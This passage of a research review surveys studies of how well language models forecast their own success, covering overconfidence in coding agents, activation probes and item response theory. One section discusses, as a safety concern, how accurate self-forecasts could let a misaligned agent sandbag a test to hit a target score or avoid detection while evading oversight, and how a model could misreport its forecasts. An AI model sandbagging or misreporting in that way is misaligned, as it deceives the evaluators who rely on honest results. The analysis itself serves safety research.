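To check whether decisions followed from the forecasts, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time. In each group, they looked for a forecast threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. The best thresholds accounted for nearly all of every model's decisions.

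The thresholds also reveal how a model weighs gains against losses. At the threshold p_T, a rational agent with wealth w should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p_T · u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u is the value it places on each level of wealth. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the rest follows one step at a time. With a threshold of 80% at zero wealth, for example, u(−1) is −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. Every model turned out to prefer more money to less and to be averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models choose approximately rationally given their forecasts, and lose money because the forecasts are too high.

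The prompt had the model state its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so the model may have chosen a decision to match its forecast. This weakens the result a little. Getting the forecast in a separate conversation would be a stricter test.

### When a model can solve the task first

Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in both coding experiments, because a model that reasons first can solve the task and then report its judgement of the finished answer as a forecast. Turning reasoning off also changes how a model behaves, so the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

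Another option is to limit what the model can write before it forecasts. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* used a prompt with such a limit, and the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b forecast its success on competition mathematics with an AUROC of 0.859. This was accurate enough to help decide when to replace a single direct attempt with repeated self-correction. When the model saw its own final answer first, its AUROC was 0.885 on a larger set of problems. But only 329 of the 423 advance forecasts were usable. If the unusable forecasts were mostly for hard problems, the AUROC on the full set could be quite different.

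Long tasks separate forecasting from solving more cleanly. An agent that has to find a fault in a large codebase must open files, run commands and react to the results, so it can't finish the work by reasoning alone before it forecasts. The separation is still imperfect if the agent may inspect the code first, because it might read the right file and work out the repair without running anything.

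### Forecasts after every step

For their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test. It estimated its chance of success after each call and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, and two from each company used reasoning.

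Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as the agents became familiar with a task, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident.

The ranking changed differently in the two families:

| Configuration | AUROC during the task, compared with after the first tool call |
|---|---|
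| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, GPT-5.1 without reasoning | Rose, and was significantly higher after submission |
| GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning | Did not show the steady rise of the other OpenAI models |
| Claude Sonnet models | Rose at first, then fell below the starting value |

The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, so their confidence at first distinguished those tasks from the ones they failed. Their confidence then rose slowly on the failed tasks too, and the difference shrank. When asked to reflect on the submitted work, several Sonnet models again became much better at ranking their attempts by likelihood of success, so they could use evidence they had left out of their running forecasts.

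The configurations with reasoning were no better than the others, and sometimes worse, in both overconfidence and AUROC. They could reason freely in this experiment, so the restriction in the first two experiments can't explain the result.

### Do the findings hold for newer agents?

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) confirms the overconfidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files. Before each attempt, a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read the code and its history, but not change or run anything.

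*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models on command-line tasks such as configuring a server. The models saw only the task description. The researchers ran each model 32 times per task to measure its success rate far more precisely than a single attempt would allow. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two small models on two benchmarks, the easier of which is TBLite.

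| Model and benchmark | Actual success | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of always forecasting the actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, SWE-bench Pro | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-bench Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 73% | 86% | – | 0.21 | 0.20 |
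| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55% | 77% | – | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42% | 80% | – | 0.40 | 0.24 |

In all six cases, predicting the model's average success rate for every task would have given a better Brier score than the model's own forecasts. GLM-5.2 came close to this baseline, but Gemini 3 Pro forecast success on almost every task and was wrong on nearly four in five.

The AUROCs on SWE-bench Pro are also low. If success rates there are as spread out as on the benchmarks Wang studied, a perfect predictor would score above 0.9. But with only 100 tasks, the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5, so neither result clearly beats guessing. Combining the models' forecasts wouldn't have helped much, because they all fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

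Recalibration can remove most of the overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished patches and reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But when the AUROC is close to 0.5, the corrected forecasts are all near the average success rate and hardly help anyone choose between tasks.

The command-line results suggest that stronger models are less overconfident, partly because they succeed more often. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line tasks. On TBLite, that training raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the average forecast by only about 3. On the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 15 points there, and Qwen3.5-9B by 41.

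One task in that benchmark shows how little a forecast may depend on which model makes it. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each forecast an 88% chance of successfully building a web service with token authentication. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, made a more accurate forecast than on the first, predicting 18% and succeeding once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

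Results from Kaddour and colleagues conflict with the 2025 finding that confidence grows during a task. They asked models to estimate their chance of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of each attempt, and the average fell every time. For Claude Opus 4.5 it went from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below the actual success rate of 27%. The drop was mostly uninformative, because it was almost as large on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed.

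The difference may come as much from the method as from the models. Barkan and colleagues asked an agent about its own work in progress. Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished work to a fresh agent and prompted it to look for signs of confusion, which could make any partial attempt look worse.

They also found that, for all three models, forecasts made before an attempt ranked tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, though the differences (2 to 9 points of AUROC) were not statistically significant. Kale found the opposite for questions with short answers, most clearly in mathematics. A wrong patch can look plausible, and the reviewing agents couldn't run tests to check it. On one task for a web browser, the agent first forecast a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the name of a required setting. A reviewing agent then saw a tidy patch and raised the estimate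 to 82%, but the patch failed.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separately measures how well an agent's confidence ranks attempts at different tasks and attempts at the same task, which a single AUROC can mix together. It tests agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simpler tasks, household chores in the text game ALFWorld. In the first few steps, the agents' stated confidence ranked attempts at different tasks well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. For attempts at the same task, the AUROC at step 0 was 0.53 in one setting and 0.40 in the other. No advance forecast can reliably beat 0.5 here, because every attempt at the same task starts from the same information.

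The agents had more information later in an attempt but used it poorly. The number of steps taken so far separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with an AUROC of 0.75 and 0.68 in the two settings, while the agents' stated confidence scored 0.65 in both. The AUROC of forecasts made during an attempt should therefore be compared with that of a step count, as well as with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

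Models controlling simulated robots show a mixture of these patterns. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight multimodal models (which take images as well as text) perform household tasks. The researchers sometimes made an action fail or moved an object without telling the model. As a task went on, the models forecast the final result more accurately but increasingly overestimated how much they had already done. They also often failed to notice that earlier progress had been undone. Some of their initial optimism about the result is excusable, because they could not know in advance which actions the researchers would disrupt.

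Overconfidence before a task has thus persisted across different models and tasks, but whether confidence rises or falls during a task varies between experiments. The three models in the SWE-bench Pro study date from late 2025, and the extent of their successors' overconfidence has not yet been measured.

### Poor forecasts as a limit on dangerous agents

Barkan and colleagues argue that models' poor forecasts of their own success currently limit what a misused or misaligned AI can do. An agent carrying out a cyberattack or trying to get around human oversight may be detected when a step fails, so it is more dangerous if it can predict which steps would fail and avoid them. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly in future models, which would remove this limit.

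Their clearest example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions but forecasts 90%, and aims for a score of 45%. It would try on half the questions and get the others wrong on purpose. It would actually score 30%, far enough below its target that the sandbagging might be detected. With accurate forecasts, it could hit the target.

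How well this limit holds depends on whether overconfidence or poor ranking causes it. An agent can make up for overconfidence by acting only on its highest forecasts, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did after a few losses. Poor ranking is harder to get around, because if an agent's forecasts are no higher for tasks it can do than for tasks it can't, no threshold will help. Learning from failure is also much less useful to an attacker than to a contractor, since the first failure may expose the attack.

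The argument also assumes that models report their forecasts honestly. Forecasts closely matched contract decisions in the models Barkan and colleagues tested, which supports that assumption for those models. But a model could make itself appear less capable of planning by stating one probability and acting on another.

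## Reading the forecast from a model's activations

A model that gives a poor forecast in words may still have useful information in its activations, and a probe can turn that information into a forecast. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model must process the problem anyway before answering. But training a probe requires problems with known outcomes and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their commercial models.

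### Building a probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Probes usually read the list at the end of the prompt, where the model can draw on the whole problem.

Lugoloobi and colleagues build their probes in five steps:

1. Sample K answers to each training problem and use the share of correct ones as its label. For a yes-or-no label, record whether the greedy answer or the majority vote was correct.
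2. Run the model once on each prompt, without generating anything, and save the residual stream at every layer for the last few tokens. These tokens are the formatting that closes the user's message and opens the model's reply.
3. For every combination of layer and token position, fit a linear model that predicts the labels from the saved numbers.
4. Use cross-validation, which scores each candidate on training problems left out of its fitting, to choose the best combination.
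5. Test the chosen probe once on new problems.

For success rates, the linear model is a ridge regression. It finds the weights w that minimize

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

where hᵢ is the activation for problem i and yᵢ its measured success rate. The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, a regression with more activation numbers than training problems could fit the labels exactly and still predict nothing. Step 4 also sets the strength of the penalty, α. For yes-or-no labels, Lugoloobi and colleagues use logistic regression with the same kind of penalty and then rescale its output into probabilities.

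Trying so many combinations inflates the best one's validation score, so only the final test gives a fair measure. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the AUROC was 0.867 in validation and 0.679 in the test. The test had only 30 problems, so chance may also account for part of the drop.

### A simpler probe and a more elaborate one

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, replace the regression with two averages. They average the activations for all questions the model answered correctly, μ_true, and for all it answered wrongly, μ_false. The difference between the averages gives a direction, w = μ_true − μ_false, and the score of a new question is its position along that direction:

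score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability. This method can't reduce the weight of activation patterns that vary for unrelated reasons, as a regression can, but it needs little data. With 160 trivia questions it already worked well, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540. Performance levelled off around the middle layers of each model.

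Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, also train on activations recorded while the model writes its answer. They treat the hidden state after each token as a position in a game that ends with a reward for a correct answer. A small neural network estimates the value V of each state, and training pulls each estimate towards the estimate for the next state:

V(s_t) = γ E[V(s_{t+1})]

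At the last token, the target is the reward. The forecast for a new problem uses only V(s₀), the value of the state before any token is generated. If γ = 1 and the reward is 1 or 0, V(s₀) is the success rate p. If γ is below 1, V(s₀) is also lower for problems that need long answers. Sampling answers takes a lot of compute, and this method could make better use of it because each answer provides hundreds of training states instead of one.

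Zhu and colleagues call a problem easy if the model solves it three times out of three, so a problem it solves 80% of the time has only a 51% chance of counting as easy. For the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their forecasts separated easy from hard problems with an AUROC of 0.94 on general questions about images, 0.93 on school science and 0.86 on visual mathematics. A method that measured agreement between sampled answers scored 0.81, 0.78 and 0.79 respectively. But their baselines don't include an ordinary probe on the same initial states, so it is unclear how much the value function helps.

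### Accuracy on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested linear probes on several small open-weight models:

- Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters
- the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B
- Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 and 7 billion parameters
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model
- GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort

The math problems came from MATH (competition problems), GSM8K, AIME and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and the programming tasks came from LiveCodeBench. Success rates were based on 50 rollouts per problem, except for GPT-OSS-20B, where they were based on five. Majority votes always used five rollouts.

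The probes were compared with three other predictors. One used only the number of words in the question. Another used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. The third was a small neural network trained on the same activations as the probe, which could find patterns that a linear probe can't.

The AMC set also has difficulty ratings for human students. These come from item response theory, a statistical model that gives each solver an ability and each problem a difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues could therefore train one probe to predict human difficulty and another to predict the model's own success rate on the same problems. The table gives Spearman correlations on 2,975 test problems:

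| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B low | GPT-OSS-20B medium | GPT-OSS-20B high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: neural network | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human difficulty: TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
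| Model success: linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model success: neural network | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Model success: TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model success: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probes predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the models' own success. With 50 rollouts per problem, noise can't explain much of this gap for the Qwen models. But a large part of human difficulty can be predicted from a problem's wording, since TF-IDF alone reached 0.72 to 0.74. The probes beat TF-IDF by 0.09 to 0.15 on human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 on model success, so the activations added slightly more on model success, even though the probes' total score was lower there.

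All the AMC probes used only 640 problems for training and another 160 for validation. The neural network has far more parameters to fit than the linear probe, so the small training set may be why it did so badly for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort.

How hard a problem is for humans also differs from how likely the model is to solve it. As reasoning effort rose, the correlation between the success probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every effort setting, the probe predicted majority-vote failures better than the human difficulty ratings did. Human difficulty was more closely related to the length of the model's reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer answers to problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

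For yes-or-no outcomes in mathematics, Lugoloobi and colleagues report AUROCs averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. The share solved is for MATH alone:

| Model and outcome | Share solved | Linear probe | Neural network | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy | 0.724 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, majority | 0.763 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
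| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy | 0.809 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority | 0.827 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, greedy | 0.525 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, majority | 0.583 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B low, majority | 0.866 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B medium, majority | 0.914 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B high, majority | 0.920 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

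On code, the target was whether at least one of five attempts passed:

| Model | Share solved | Linear probe | Neural network | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B low | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B medium | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
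| GPT-OSS-20B high | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The code probes are less impressive when compared with TF-IDF, which scored between 0.83 and 0.86 for the three weaker models and slightly beat the probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. TF-IDF may do well here because LiveCodeBench takes its tasks from several contest websites, which differ in both wording and difficulty.

### Does longer reasoning hide the signal?

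For GPT-OSS-20B in mathematics, the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the neural network scored 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning leaves the information about success in the activations but in a form that a linear probe can't read well. The separate results for each set of problems don't support this:

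| Test set | Problems | Low | Medium | High | Neural network, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The average gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as MATH's 5,000. At high effort the model solved 28 of the 30, so the AUROC depends on how a predictor ranks the two failures. Random guessing there would give AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.21. Without AIME, the linear probe's average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77, and at high effort the probe beats the neural network on both remaining sets.

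The AMC problems, which the average leaves out, provide a better test. There the probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.735 to 0.691, and with 2,975 test problems that drop is too large to be chance. But the model also improved a lot on this set, from 60% solved to 84%. When failures become rarer, a correlation falls even if the AUROC does not. For a yes-or-no outcome and predictions without ties, the Spearman correlation is

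ρ = √(12 s(1 − s)) × (A − 1/2)

where s is the share of problems solved and A the AUROC. If the AUROC had stayed at 0.793, the correlation would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.37. With the actual AUROC of 0.691 it is 0.24, so the rarity of failures explains about half the fall. In the experiment on success rates, having only five rollouts per problem lowers the correlation further.

The other half is a real loss of predictability, but it isn't specific to activations. On the same AMC problems, the AUROC of TF-IDF fell from 0.692 to 0.625. The probe and TF-IDF each lost 35% of their margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing. If reasoning had only made the activations harder to read, TF-IDF should have lost less, because it doesn't use them.

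A more likely explanation is that extra reasoning fixes the failures that are easiest to predict, such as those on problems with long calculations. Slips and faulty reference answers then make up a larger share of the remaining failures. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong, for example, they would account for 5% of failures at low effort and 12% at high effort.

Paganelli and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B at low and high effort on MATH problems in nine languages other than English. When probes were trained and tested in the same language, the AUROC fell from 0.721 at low effort to 0.690 at high effort, a much smaller drop than in the three-set average.

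Some evidence suggests that reasoning models are harder to probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH. Probes had an AUROC of 0.77 for the base version, 0.84 for the general chat version, 0.85 for the mathematics version and 0.74 for the reasoning version. But these versions differ in more than the length of their reasoning, and the probe for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort scored 0.855 on the same problems.

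### Transfer to other subjects

A probe is more useful if it also works on kinds of problems it wasn't trained on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their directions only on trivia and tested them on other questions. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and took one greedy answer per question.

They compared the directions with two alternatives. The first was a logistic regression on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text, here from a separate OpenAI model. The second was the model's own stated confidence. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models:

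| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Text embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

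On trivia, the embeddings did better than the direction for five of the six models, and a more flexible classifier on the same embeddings did better for all six. The activations had an advantage only on new kinds of question. This suggests that the embedding classifiers learned which trivia topics a model is weak on, and that this helps little with birth years or sums.

The 0.91 for stated confidence on arithmetic is from Llama 3.3 70B, whose direction scored 0.84. Elsewhere its stated confidence was much less accurate.

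Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude from the poor GSM8K results that success at factual questions and success at mathematical reasoning correspond to different directions. Their data partly support this. Classifiers trained on GSM8K were 65% to 67% accurate, compared with 50% for those trained on trivia, so the activations contained some information about success that the trivia direction did not capture.

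However, the models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 36%, while Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 69%. The prompt may have led the models to answer without working through the problem, so the result may not apply to models that reason step by step.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how well probes transfer from one mathematics dataset to another, using models that wrote out their reasoning. For six of their seven model configurations, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.73 on GSM8K, while probes trained on GSM8K itself scored between 0.63 and 0.77. For the seventh, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the MATH probe scored 0.52 on GSM8K and the GSM8K probe scored 0.64.

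Transfer from GSM8K to MATH was less reliable. The Qwen probes still scored 0.76 to 0.80, but those for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 0.85 to between 0.54 and 0.66. GPT-OSS-20B rarely fails on GSM8K, so its probes were trained on few failures. Collecting training problems that the model often fails may matter more than matching the test set.

The same experiment includes a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for a probe trained on GSM8K and tested on AIME 2025. The model solved one of the 30 problems, and the probe happened to rank it first.

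### Transfer to other languages

Changing the language while keeping the mathematics the same affects calibration more than ranking. Paganelli and colleagues trained ridge probes on 2,100 MATH problems, either all in English, spread over ten languages, or all in the language of the test. They kept every translation of a problem in the same split, so no probe was tested on a problem it had seen in another language. These are averages over eight model configurations and the nine languages other than English:

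| Training problems | AUROC | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 in English | 0.697 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 210 in each of ten languages | 0.724 | 0.154 | 0.038 |
| 2,100 in the test language | 0.746 | 0.149 | 0.032 |

Training the probe in English instead of the test language lowered AUROC by about 5 points, but it tripled the calibration error. One reason is that the models are much better at mathematics in English. Qwen3-4B had a success rate of 0.72 in English and about 0.50 on average in the other languages, so a probe trained in English will overestimate success in the others if it doesn't fully adjust for the language.

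A single correction can't fix the English-trained probe's calibration error, because the error differs between languages. Paganelli and colleagues fitted one correction curve to all the languages together, but the English-trained probe for Qwen3-4B still had more than twice the calibration error of the probe trained on ten languages. Spreading the same number of training problems across the languages removed most of the error without extra rollouts.

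The loss of ranking ability also varied between models. It was 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 8.7 points for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, whose English-trained probe fell to an AUROC of 0.60.

### What the probes detect

Like P(IK), a probe might detect only how hard a question is in general, not the model's own abilities. One way to test this is to predict one model's success from another model's activations. Paganelli and colleagues did this to save computation in routing. They predicted the success of all eight configurations from Qwen3-4B's activations, with a separate linear predictor for each.

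After training on ten languages, these predictors had an average AUROC of 0.734, slightly above the 0.724 for probes on each model's own activations. For GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, Qwen3-4B's activations gave 0.693, while GPT-OSS-20B's own gave 0.669. A model's own activations therefore had no general advantage. Each predictor still learned from its target model's results, so it could learn which kinds of question that model fails without access to its internals.

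A model's own activations did help when the training problems were all in English. Their average AUROC in the other languages was 0.697, compared with 0.684 for Qwen3-4B's activations, and the difference was nearly 10 points for GPT-OSS-20B at low effort. A model's own activations may contain information about how well it handles each language that another model's activations do not.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found another sign that the activations reflect more than difficulty. Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt asked for a specific answer, and the questions that got this reply had even lower scores than those the models answered incorrectly. This fits the idea that the direction tracks a model's confidence, although obscure questions would produce the same pattern.

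Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, trained probes to predict the length of a model's reasoning, measured as the number of tokens Qwen3.5-4B wrote for each of 497 olympiad problems. From the prompt alone, probes on four models predicted this length with a Spearman correlation of 0.77 to 0.79. The four probes ranked the problems almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.93. Surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation in the probes' output.

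The researchers then pushed Qwen3.5-4B's activations along the probe's direction. The probe's output at later layers changed, but the length of the reasoning did not. So a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, at least along that direction. The researchers tested only one layer and one strength, so a larger change might have had an effect.

The length estimate was meant to predict whether a correct answer would survive changes to the problem, such as rewording or an added contradiction. On competition problems, correct answers to easier problems were more likely to survive, with an AUROC of 0.88. On MATH the relationship reversed, and the AUROC was 0.35. A forecast that relies on difficulty can fail if the link between difficulty and the outcome changes.

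In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) applied the strictest control for difficulty. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times on every token. The model answered synthetic logic questions about whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules.

Because a program generated the questions, Kirin could describe their difficulty with a few numerical features, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. Adding the activation at the last prompt token to these features raised the AUROC by only 0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.058. On GSM8K problems the gain was 0.012, with a much wider interval.

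Despite these results, probes may still be useful on ordinary problems. Kirin's features included the correct option and the depth of the proof, which nobody would know for a new question. No short list of features captures the difficulty of natural problems, and a probe may be able to estimate it with little compute. But a probe that beats question length and TF-IDF, as those of Lugoloobi and colleagues do, may still be detecting difficulty that these simple baselines miss.

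### Readings taken during an answer

Some studies also apply probes after the model has started to write. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions made before the first token with predictions made at every tenth of the answer. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, with the problems chosen so that each model got half of them right and guessing would be 50% accurate. The probe was a small neural network, and the baseline was BERT, an older language model that used only the text of the prompt.

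| Model and problems | BERT, before the answer | Probe, before the answer | Probe, halfway | Probe, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
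| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 71.4% |

Waiting until the model had written half its answer raised the probe's accuracy by at most 2.4 points, and lowered it for Llama on the school exams. Waiting for the complete answer helped a lot only in algebra. Before the model started answering, the probe beat BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 points, though with 1,000 test problems the smallest of these differences could easily be chance.

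Afzal and colleagues cut answers off at 512 tokens, although Llama's answers to the olympiad problems averaged 402. If many failures were answers cut off by this limit, the probe may have been predicting length as much as correctness. Kirin found that such a limit can matter on GSM8K, where 61% of Ouro-RLTT's responses counted as correct with a 224-token limit. With a 448-token limit, 94% of the responses that contained a readable answer counted as correct.

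A reading taken late in an answer may also come after the model has stated its conclusion. Kirin's earlier tests stopped just before the line for the final answer, but in one set of logic questions, 56% of the readable answers had given the correct conclusion by then. Kirin therefore switched to the first 48 tokens of the reasoning and excluded any answer that stated a conclusion within them.

In a first experiment with this method, a probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758. The log-probabilities of the tokens, which indicate how likely the model considered each word it wrote, gave only 0.515. Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 new questions and added features of the question to the baseline:

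| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities only | 0.530 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states only | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states added 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excluded zero depended on how the software split the questions for cross-validation. It excluded zero in 16 of the 31 splits tried.

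Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question holds difficulty constant, but this test works only for readings taken during the answers. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, while the log-probabilities and question features did so in 52%. The first 48 tokens therefore contained information about whether that particular attempt would succeed.

Much of this information was also in the text, since TF-IDF on the same tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs. Both methods may have been detecting how early an answer reached its conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion first. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where this happened, but in only 52% of the rest.

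The probe was right in 53% of same-question pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on another version of the Ouro model. The intervals for both figures included the 50% expected from guessing, so it isn't clear that the result extends beyond one model and one kind of logic question.

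## Forecasting from problem text and other models' results

Users who cannot see a model's activations can forecast whether it will solve a problem by using the problem's text and a table of which models solved which problems. Such tables often exist already, since some leaderboards publish every model's result on every question.

### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, turns a model's ability and a problem's difficulty into a chance of success:

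P(correct) = sigmoid(a(θ − z)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the problem's difficulty, and a sets how quickly the chance of success changes with the gap between them. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. With a = 2, the chances are 88% and 12%. For multiple-choice questions, a parameter g accounts for lucky guesses, and the formula becomes g + (1 − g) × sigmoid(a(θ − z)). With four options (g = 0.25) and a = 1, the 27% chance rises to 45%.

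We can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so we have to estimate them from the table. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to the results of 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. They used the simplest version, the Rasch model, which fixes a at 1 and leaves out guessing. They assumed that abilities follow a bell curve, then found the question difficulties that make the recorded results most likely, averaged over that curve. Once the difficulties are known, a new model's ability is the value of θ that best fits its own results.

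The researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them with an average AUROC of 0.83. Estimating a separate ability for each model on each dataset raised this to 0.87. Adding steepness and guessing parameters for each question did not help, probably because there were too few models to estimate them reliably.

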